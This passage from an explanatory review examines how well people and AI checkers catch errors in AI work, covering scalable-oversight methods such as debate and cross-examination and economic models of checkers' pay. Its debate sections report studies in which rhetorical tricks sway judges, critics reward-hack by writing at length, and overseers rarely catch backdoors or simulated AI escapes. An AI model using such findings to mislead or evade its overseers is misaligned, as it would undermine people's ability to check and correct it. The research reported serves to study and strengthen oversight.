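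The paper's version of subtask delegation, which used Gemini, had a similar effect. The AI filled in most of the parts, so people mainly reviewed its answers. People were also worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans with either kind of help. They recognised 89.7% without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind, although help also came with fewer false alarms about safe plans. These figures compare groups of raters and don't come from a controlled trial, so part of the difference may have other causes.

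*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers, shows how checks fail even when people check a lot. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic tests in two, and contained a silent defect, one the tests did not reveal, in the other two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

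Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. But they checked something specific that the task required in only 40 cases, and obtained evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means.

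One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Participants could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but to choose that test they had to think about how the code might be wrong. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't expose the error. People who found defects spent an average of nearly 11 minutes on the task, compared with about 6 for those who missed them, and spent more of that time without typing.

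Feedback helped participants fix more silent defects. After they saw their results for the first three tasks, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people were in the second group.

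The agent in this study wasn't a better programmer than every participant. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. So people miss errors they are able to find, even when the agent's first version was wrong in four tasks out of six. If a better agent were wrong only once in a hundred tasks, people would have much less reason to spend 11 minutes looking for errors, which would probably also be harder to see.

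### Where people still add accuracy

The table compares people alone, AI alone and the two together in the experiments that measured all three. In the kidney figures, a case counts as right if any of up to three diagnoses was correct.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Mixed questions, with routing | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
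| Difficult kidney cases | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Business analysis and writing, best models | 3.5 out of 7 | Above 6 out of 7 | About 4.3 out of 7 |

Only the bird-watchers clearly improved on the AI, and they were better at the task than it was. But people who are worse than the AI overall can still be useful if they are right in some of the cases where it is wrong and someone notices when that happens. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors had a 0.41 correlation with an AI model's, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a 0.60 correlation with each other. A person can therefore give a better second opinion than another AI of similar accuracy.

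Combining independent opinions can exploit this difference. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that groups containing both people and AI diagnosed written cases most accurately. Such a group has an advantage over a doctor who edits an AI's answer, because no single person can discard a right answer that the others support. However, the AI systems were older than today's, and paying several doctors for every case is expensive.

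Scientific peer review is a stronger example, with expert checkers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Three human reviewers raised an average of 11.5 distinct issues per paper, while three AI reviewers raised 3.1 because the AIs mostly repeated each other.

Many of the human criticisms were poor, so the number of good ones matters more. Three human reviewers raised 3.9 issues per paper that were correct, important, well supported and different from anyone else's. Two people and one AI also raised 3.9, with fewer weak criticisms to read through. Three AIs raised 1.8. A journal could apparently replace one of its three reviewers with an AI without reducing quality, but would lose useful criticism if it replaced all three. The human reviewers were experts assessing other people's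 research, and it isn't clear that they would find as much in a paper by an AI that knew the subject better than they did.

Physicists can still see some things that a leading AI misses. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests AI on whole research projects instead of single calculations and classifies the failures of GPT-6 Astra. One category is a lack of expert intuition or experience. For example, when the AI analyzed the sources of error in an experiment, it left out Rydberg decay, in which highly excited atoms lose energy. A physicist who had worked with such atoms might ask about this immediately. In other cases, the AI had read the relevant instruction but lacked the experience to apply it properly.

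The AI that solved 49 of Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems can therefore still need an expert's help with a project. The difference is that someone had already turned each problem into a calculation with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues think, from their own experience with the models, that people are still better at choosing interesting questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Much of this work is deciding what is wanted rather than finding errors.

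### What the checker has to know

General competence isn't enough to make an objection worth acting on. In terms of the AI's error rate e and the checker's catch rate d and false alarm rate f, an objection is more likely to be correct than mistaken only if

d / f > (1 − e) / e

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the checker must be more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one for most objections to be correct. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the checker must be more than 99 times as likely.

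A checker who catches 60% of wrong answers and objects to 5% of right ones is 12 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, about 57% of the checker's objections are correct, but if it is wrong 1% of the time, only 11% are. Replacing the AI's answer whenever the checker objects would then do more harm than good, even if the checker's own answer was right every time the AI was wrong. A second look may still be worthwhile, since 11% is much higher than 1% and a missed error could do serious damage. So the checker should be able to send work back for a second look, but not to overrule the AI.

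To reach a ratio of 99, the checker has to know a fact, or run a test, that would rarely count against a correct answer. Unease is too vague for that. If a customer is charged $50 and refunded $50, and the program shows a balance of $50, the program is almost certainly wrong, however good its author usually is. Likewise, a patient who tells the doctor they stopped taking a drug last week can expose an error in a prescription renewal, even if the AI worked it out perfectly from the records.

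The fact also has to be new to the AI. A doctor who objects to a diagnosis because of an unusual blood test adds nothing if the AI has already taken the test into account, and may be counting the same evidence twice. A short explanation of the AI's reasons could show the doctor whether it overlooked the test, but a confident explanation can also persuade people to accept a mistake.

Information only helps checkers who understand what it means. In five of the programming cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect and failed to recognise it. If the information is easy to write down, the employer can also give it to the AI at the start. The patient's news about the drug could go straight to the chatbot, which would then make the right recommendation without correction. People keep an advantage for longer when they know things that are hard to put into a prompt, such as what usually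 goes wrong in a particular laboratory, or can find out things the AI can't observe.

An employer can measure whether its checkers have such knowledge by keeping the AI's original answers alongside the final ones and establishing which were right in a sample of cases. The checkers' contribution is the number of wrong answers they corrected minus the number of right answers they spoiled. Merali's participants would have made a negative contribution with the best models, even though most were experienced in the work and earned more for doing it well.

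## Can AI help people check work they could not judge alone?

A checker who doesn't know enough to object to an AI's answer might get the missing knowledge from another AI. Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger AI's work.

The simplest method is an AI critic, which points out possible faults for a person to check. An AI can also split a task into parts until each is small enough for a person to judge. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, combines the two methods. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and each attacks the weakest part of the other's case, so the dispute should narrow to a point that a human judge can settle.

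### A dispute over a million receipts

Suppose an AI adds up a shop's million receipts for the year and reports a total of $48,216,300. At ten seconds a receipt, a bookkeeper would need nearly 2,800 hours to repeat the sum. Instead, the owner has the AI write down the running total after every receipt and asks a second AI to find a mistake. The second AI points to line 612,408, where the receipt is for $10 but the running total goes from $29,530,112 to $29,530,212. The owner adds $10 to the first figure, gets $29,530,122 and rejects the report.

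The owner checks only one addition, but an honest AI can win whether it reports the total or challenges it. A list that starts at zero and adds every receipt correctly ends at the right total, so if the reported total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, and the second AI can point to it. If every line is right, any line the second AI challenges will turn out to be correct when the owner checks it.

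*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-examination and works out how much the judge has to read. For a calculation with m steps, each a simple operation on single bits, the judge needs at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. The log₂(m) bits identify the disputed step, and the other three are its two inputs and its output. A million steps require about 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one.

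The same paper proves that the judge's reading grows this slowly for every question that debate can settle efficiently. One such question is whether a sudoku has only one solution. If the opposing debater can't produce a second solution, the judge can treat that as evidence that there isn't one.

That evidence is only as reliable as the opposing debater. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real models would need so few judgments.

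### When nobody can find the false step

A dishonest AI with ordinary limits can write a long, flawed argument in which no single step looks wrong. Its opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for AI to help people check some kinds of argument they could not judge alone. In its example, an AI defends a statistical assumption on the grounds that most papers in the field are correct and support it. The AI lists two-thirds of the field's papers as meeting that description. If no more than half actually do, at least a quarter of the listed papers don't belong there. An opponent who picks ten listed papers at random then has at least a 94% chance of finding one that doesn't belong.

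If the AI says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single false entry could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let the opponent object that the argument depends too much on single pieces of evidence. If the objection is right, the AI loses, so it must find a sturdier argument, which some true claims may not have.

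If judging a paper is also too hard for a person, the AI splits that question again. If the opponent has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, it has a 1 in 64 chance of following false claims down through three levels. About 190 attempts, each ending in one human judgment, would give a 95% chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. If every claim splits into 99 others, that level has nearly a million claims, so people would judge far fewer claims than if they checked them all. But Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people to judge.

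People will also get some of those judgments wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for this in its version of an interactive proof, an exchange in which a checker questions a more powerful prover before accepting a claim. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and the person carries out 99% of checks correctly. With five checks, about 3% of false claims and 95% of true ones get through. With 50, almost no false claims get through, but people wrongly reject about 40% of true ones.

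Random checks are also poor at finding rare flaws. In an example from the same paper, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts, such as a speaker who has to be in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random finds the problem 1% of the time. An opposing AI that had read the whole schedule could point to it.

### Debates with human judges

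Experiments with debate up to 2024 gave mixed results. Short debates about a text didn't make judges more accurate. Debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but this may only be because the quotations gave the judge information. When judges and debaters had the same material, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

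In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

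Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in half the cases and the false one in the other half. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

A score of 57.6% is still low when guessing gives 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people in which the number who were right rose from 38 to 53. If all 92 had guessed at random after reading the debate, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. Many had also started with false beliefs, so a debate that left everyone unsure would have raised the score to about 50%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can weaken a false belief, but much weaker evidence that people can then tell which side is right.

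People were right more often when they were very confident. Among everyone who read a debate about the statement they were judging, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence.

Carro and colleagues got the best result when they reanalysed the answers as group votes, giving more weight to confident people. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy.

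Voting also takes more people per verdict. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 61% of the time. Reaching 90% would take about 70 people, and more if they share misconceptions. Few buyers would pay 70 people to settle one question, even though weak AI assistance could in theory employ many judges this way.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Voting didn't significantly help the AI judges. GPT-5.2 was right far more often without a debate than people were with one, so an employer who wanted only the right answer would have had no reason to ask the people.

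Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, and skilled rhetoric could cancel that advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an appeal to the first facts the reader had seen. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

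That is about as large as the margin by which Carro and colleagues' participants beat guessing. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also had only one side use the tricks in each debate, so they couldn't test whether the effects would cancel out if both sides used them equally well.

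### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success by using people only where the AI was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people and an AI with a search engine whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

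The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people should judge barely helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. In Jain and colleagues' study, confidence tracked accuracy closely, and people stayed fairly accurate on sentences that were hard for the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but dividing the work at many other thresholds also did better than the AI alone.

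They then tested which kinds of help made people more accurate on the 280 hard sentences. Showing the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing an argument for each verdict, as in a one-round debate, made no clear difference.

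Using the verdicts of people who had seen the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters scored 82.7% on the full set without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered it. Routing still gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

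The human work took a lot of time for what it added. At about five or six ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, judging 280 sentences takes roughly 100 hours. The AI judged the other 85% of the sentences alone. The best combination gave about 69 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or one for every hour and a half of human work. That much time would be worth spending on a false statement about a drug dose, but probably not on one about a film's release date.

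### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested what happens when people see the AI's answer and know that it is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and then questioned an older OpenAI model about them. They scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

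Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall. People who correctly disagreed with the model had often noticed it contradicting itself. A newer model that contradicts itself less would give people fewer clues.

The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each, with GPT-4's answer in front of them and about 20 minutes of online research per question. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of points to look up. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

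The freelancers earned at least $17.50 per question. An employer paying that rate would have received verdicts slightly less accurate than the answers it already had.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That helps only while people can answer some questions that the model can't, so the benefit shrinks as models improve.

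The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), warns that these results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general, because the methods were so simple. The models were also old. Jain and colleagues' raters could do online research too, but they did best with help that hid the AI's verdict, and their judgments mattered only where the AI was unsure. Those differences may explain why research helped in one setting and not the other, though nobody has tested the two setups on the same questions.

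### Debates with AI judges

Many recent experiments use a weaker AI as the judge, which is cheaper than hiring people. These experiments can show when a weak judge benefits from help, but people may respond differently to the same help.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge's catch rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false alarm rate hardly changed. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

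In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if a critic has to be better than the judge to be useful, the buyer could just accept the critic's verdict. A human judge would then be useful only if they caught the critic's mistakes or the buyer didn't trust the critic.

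In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers cooperate instead of competing. On 620 hard questions where exactly one adviser was right at first, the two looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. A weaker AI judge then picked the right answer 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a debate and about 20% when it worked alone.

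But the judge contributed almost nothing. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", the judge nearly always accepted it. The better adviser's first answers were right 64.6% of the time, so a buyer who knew which adviser was better could have skipped the discussion and the judge.

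Developers can also use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that debate kept a weaker AI judge reliable for longer, but critics learned to win by writing at length unless the researchers set a length limit.

Checking gets harder as the gap in ability between judge and producer grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. The researchers had AI overseers play against AIs that were trying to defeat them. They used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

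| Task for the overseer | Estimated success when the final AI is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best number of steps in the chain, and they fall further for stronger AIs. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each check works 80% of the time, three checks all succeed only 51% of the time. Debate performed best because stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them.

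If such chains became reliable, most of the overseers in them would be AIs. People would check the first model and perhaps a sample of later results, however long the chain was.

### How many human judgments are enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how much the judge has to read because human time is usually one of the most expensive parts of oversight. Researchers therefore try to get as much oversight as possible from each human judgment. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses cross-examination for the same purpose in tasks where the answers to the judge's questions can vary at random. The number of questions grows more slowly than the size of the task.

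Better oversight may therefore need fewer paid checkers. Suppose a firm's reviewers spend two hours on each report that an AI writes, and a debate cuts this to six minutes without letting more errors through. The same reviewers could then check 20 times as many reports, but unless the firm wants people to check that many, it will need fewer hours of their work.

Demand could grow that much, especially for work that nobody could check before. A firm that has never risked using AI for engineering calculations might start once its staff can judge the results, which would create new work for them. But the amount of new work would still be limited, because each debate would need little work from the judge. And if the method left people close to guessing, the firm would have no reason to pay them to judge.

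The remaining questions may also need little skill. The shop owner had to add $10 to a running total, which any adult could do and a computer could do for almost nothing. Cross-examination saves the most human time on tasks with exact steps, where software can also settle the final dispute. People are harder to replace when the last question requires judgement, such as whether a study supports a claim. Arguments like these may keep needing many human judgements, because Li and colleagues' limit applies to them.

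Some methods need more human judgments than ordinary checking does. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking narrow specialists which answers they can rule out. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness doesn't involve the heart without knowing what it is. Suppose each question has four options, specialists rule out one wrong option at random, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. They will then rule out the AI's answer in about 6.7% of cases, and multiplying that by three gives the AI's error rate.

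Estimating that rate to within 4 percentage points or so would take about 1,400 of these partial verdicts, compared with 400 from experts who knew the full answer. This method could keep specialists useful even when none of them can judge a whole diagnosis. But it measures how often an AI is right across many cases, so a hospital would need the 1,400 verdicts only once for each new system, however many patients the system went on to diagnose.

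## What do economic models predict for the pay and number of human checkers?

If better methods let one person check 20 times as much work, employers will need fewer checkers unless the amount of work worth checking also grows 20-fold. Some economic models predict high pay for the few people who can check AI's work, while others predict that pay will depend on the price of the computing that could replace them. These predictions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what AI can't do.

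### Judgment as a complement to AI

Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable, as with taxis and buses. People who expect checking to pay well assume that it complements AI's output, so that a check is worth more when AI produces more.

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) makes an early version of this argument. It treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using known information to fill in missing information. A decision also requires judgment, which the paper defines as working out how good or bad each possible result would be.

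One example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. AI can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also has to know what its mistakes would cost. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs $500 and refusing a genuine one costs $20 in lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 3.8% chance of fraud. If refusing a genuine payment actually costs $50, the threshold should be 9.1%.

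Prediction can make judgment more valuable because it is little use knowing the best response to a situation you can't recognise. Agrawal and colleagues show that the two are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. But judgment can be valuable without employing many people, because once the bank has chosen a threshold, software can apply it to a million payments. If AI becomes nearly certain about every payment, thresholds of 3.8% and 9.1% lead to the same decisions, so the bank has less reason to pay for careful judgment.

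The model is also about judgment, meaning deciding what is wanted, rather than finding errors, and it assumes that only people can exercise this judgment. The person who earns more may not be the one who used to make the prediction. In the paper's radiology example, a machine reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Someone has to decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile, but that could be another doctor instead of the radiologist.

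### The skill closest to checking

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) later divided work into three skills. Implementation is doing the work. Opportunity judgment is noticing a chance to improve it. Payoff judgment is knowing what to do with the result, such as reading a draft and deciding whether it serves its purpose. AI tools substitute for implementation skill, so people who are bad at implementation gain most from them.

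Opportunity judgment always complements the tools. In the simplest version of the model, a worker keeps improving a product until they can't see anything else to improve. If the chance of spotting another improvement is γ each time, and each improvement is worth M after costs, the expected value of the whole process is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

A worker who spots the next improvement half the time makes one improvement on average, while a worker who spots it 80% of the time makes four. If AI raises the value of each improvement from $10 to $20, the first worker gains $10 and the second gains $40.

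Payoff judgment, the closest of the three to checking, complements AI only if the work succeeds more often with the tool than without it. The success rate may not rise, because people put in less effort when they have a tool. Suppose a tool would raise the rate from 60% to 80% if the worker tried as hard as before, but the worker relaxes and it falls to 55%. Someone with good payoff judgment then has less successful work to recognise.

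In the 2025 model, better tools might also delay full automation. An automated system relies on judgment that somebody fixed in advance, so it adapts less well than a person. If a person spots the next improvement 80% of the time and the system 72%, the person makes four improvements and the system about 2.6. Better tools make each improvement by a person more valuable, so this gap matters more.

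However, the model doesn't allow the automated system's judgment to be better than the person's. If the system could spot the next improvement 88% of the time, it would make about 7.3 improvements, compared with the person's four, and the same arithmetic would favour automation. In earlier experiments, such as the one with difficult kidney cases, AI gave better answers than the people who decided whether to accept them.

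### The cost of verifying

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI to acquire both kinds of judgment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can.) They argue that the scarce input will be people's time to check work, rather than their judgment. For example, a manager who can recognise good work from one AI agent doesn't have time to check the work of a hundred.

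Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

c_H = w(S) · t / S

where S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage that this experience commands, and t is the time until the truth about the work comes out. For a programming error that stops the code from running, t is a fraction of a second. For an investment in a new company, it is years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee a result without waiting for it.

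Suppose a novice with one unit of experience earns $50 an hour and takes four hours to check a piece of work, so the check costs $200. An expert with four units of experience takes one hour. The expert's check also costs $200 if experts earn $200 an hour, but it costs $400 if they are so scarce that they earn $400 an hour. Catalini and colleagues think pay may well rise faster than experience in this way, which would make the best checkers too expensive for most work.

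The delay t lasts until the results of the work are in. A person might read a business strategy in an hour, but the model assumes they are responsible for it throughout the delay and includes the cost of all that time. Much of the cost in this formula is therefore for responsibility rather than for finding errors.

A firm uses AI for a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and has a person check the result if the cost of a human check, c_H, is below the most the firm would pay for one. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. For example, suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, AI is cheaper than people for 60 of them, and human checks are affordable for 50. If 30 tasks are in both groups, the verifiable share is 30%.

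Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two groups the measurability gap, which is 10 percentage points here. The gap understates the amount of unchecked work, because AI can cheaply do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. They acknowledge this and treat the total amount of unchecked work as the real source of risk. If AI could do all 100 tasks cheaply, the number with a human check would rise from 30 to 50, and so would the number without one.

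The model predicts that checking will increase at first, up to a limit, and that the limit will fall if AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers mainly where failures are expensive and the firm has to pay for them, as in medicine, finance and defence. Even there, experts would check only samples, and the best may work for a few companies that guarantee AI's work. A small group would then be paid very well, but there might not be jobs for everyone else.

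### Testing the argument for scarce checkers

Part of this conclusion follows from a definition. Once a check becomes measurable, the model reclassifies it from verification to execution, the kind of work that AI takes over. The paper's example is a unit test, an automatic test of one part of a program. Likewise, a customs clerk who compares the weight on a declaration with the packing list is doing verification today, but the comparison becomes execution once software makes it. Machines can therefore never take over human verification in this model, because any check they take over is reclassified as execution. The definition doesn't determine how much verification will be left for people.

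The paper's own formula for AI checking also removes the human cost. If a firm can use either a person or an AI as the checker, the cost of a check is

c = min(w(S) · t / S, ξ / K)

where K is the amount of computing power available and ξ measures how much computing a check needs. Suppose a human check costs $40 and an AI check costs $10. If K grows a hundredfold, the AI check costs 10 cents, and the human wage no longer affects the result.

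Catalini and colleagues respond that such checks give false confidence, because the AI that checks has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. They add a penalty for this, which makes AI drift away from what people want much faster when only AI checks it. The case for human checkers then depends on the size of the penalty, which they assume is large but do not estimate.

The evidence so far suggests a moderate penalty. In the earlier example, a second AI checker caught more than a quarter of the errors the first had missed, despite the overlap found among leading models. People's errors also overlap with AI's, though somewhat less. A buyer might therefore pay more for a human second opinion than for an AI's, but probably not thousands of times more.

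The model also implies that a firm should spend less on verification as AI becomes better aligned with what people want, although it should spend more as its liability or its use of AI work increases. If the harm from each unchecked piece of work falls by 90%, the same checks prevent a tenth as much loss. The clerk's maximum fee fell for the same reason when the importer switched to a better AI.

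Checkers may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections can become AI training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Suppose a firm offers each of 1,000 experts $5,000 for a set of corrections, and each set costs the profession $50,000 in future fees. One expert's share of that loss is only $50, and refusing alone would barely slow the replacement, so accepting looks sensible. But if all 1,000 accept, each loses $50,000 in future fees in exchange for $5,000.

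### An assumed share of human oversight

Gan is more explicit about the assumption that protects checkers. Some evaluation stays human however capable AI becomes, on the grounds that people can't fully hand over certification, liability and ownership of a decision. The human labour needed for each unit of an occupation's output is

H = e·s + (1 − e)·r

Here e is the share of the occupation's tasks that are execution, whereas in the formula for the value of a check it is an error rate. The variable s is the human labour that each execution task still needs, and it falls as AI improves. The oversight residual, r, is the share of evaluation work assumed to stay human.

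In Gan's example, r is 0.5 and s starts at 1. An occupation that is 60% execution then needs 0.8 units of labour, and one that is 40% execution needs 0.7. If AI reduces s by 10%, the labour needed falls by 7.5% in the first occupation and 5.7% in the second. Evaluation therefore gives workers some protection while AI is still taking over execution.

The protection looks weaker if AI eventually does all the execution (s = 0). Even if half of the evaluation stays human permanently (r = 0.5), labour per unit of output falls by 75% in the execution-heavy occupation and by 57% in the other. If r is 0.1, the falls are 94% and 87%. To employ as many people as before, the execution-heavy occupation would have to produce four times as much if r is 0.5, and 16 times as much if r is 0.1. Gan's employment data don't show how large r is.

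Gan also models what happens when output grows faster than the number of checkers. Suppose software can do 20% of the checking, and people can cover half of the rest. The share of work checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If AI doubles the output and the number of checkers stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

When output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, people still check 400, and the number left unchecked rises from 400 to 1,200. Whether this raises checkers' pay depends on what the extra checks are worth. An employer who would lose $21 on each extra check has no reason to hire anyone to do them, however much work goes unchecked.

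An employer who wants to restore the checked share to 60% could double the number of human checkers. In Gan's formula, the employer could also do this with the existing staff by raising the share of checking that software can do from 20% to about 47%. If software could do all the checking, everything would get checked no matter how much output grew.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes instead that AI can do every kind of valuable work without human help, given enough computing power, and that the amount of computing power keeps growing. Some tasks may still need so much computing that it is cheaper to leave them to people.

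Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Unless the economy does more of it, growth stops or an extra unit of it becomes enormously valuable. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's main result is that AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people.

Human checkers can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing, so scarcity won't keep raising their pay. Suppose checking is a bottleneck and the number of human checkers is fixed. As output grows, each check becomes more valuable and checkers earn more. But if $500 of computing can provide an equally good check, no checker can earn more than $500 for one. By raising their pay, scarcity also makes it worthwhile to replace them. If checking is supplementary, people may keep doing it, but only while they cost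 less than the computing.

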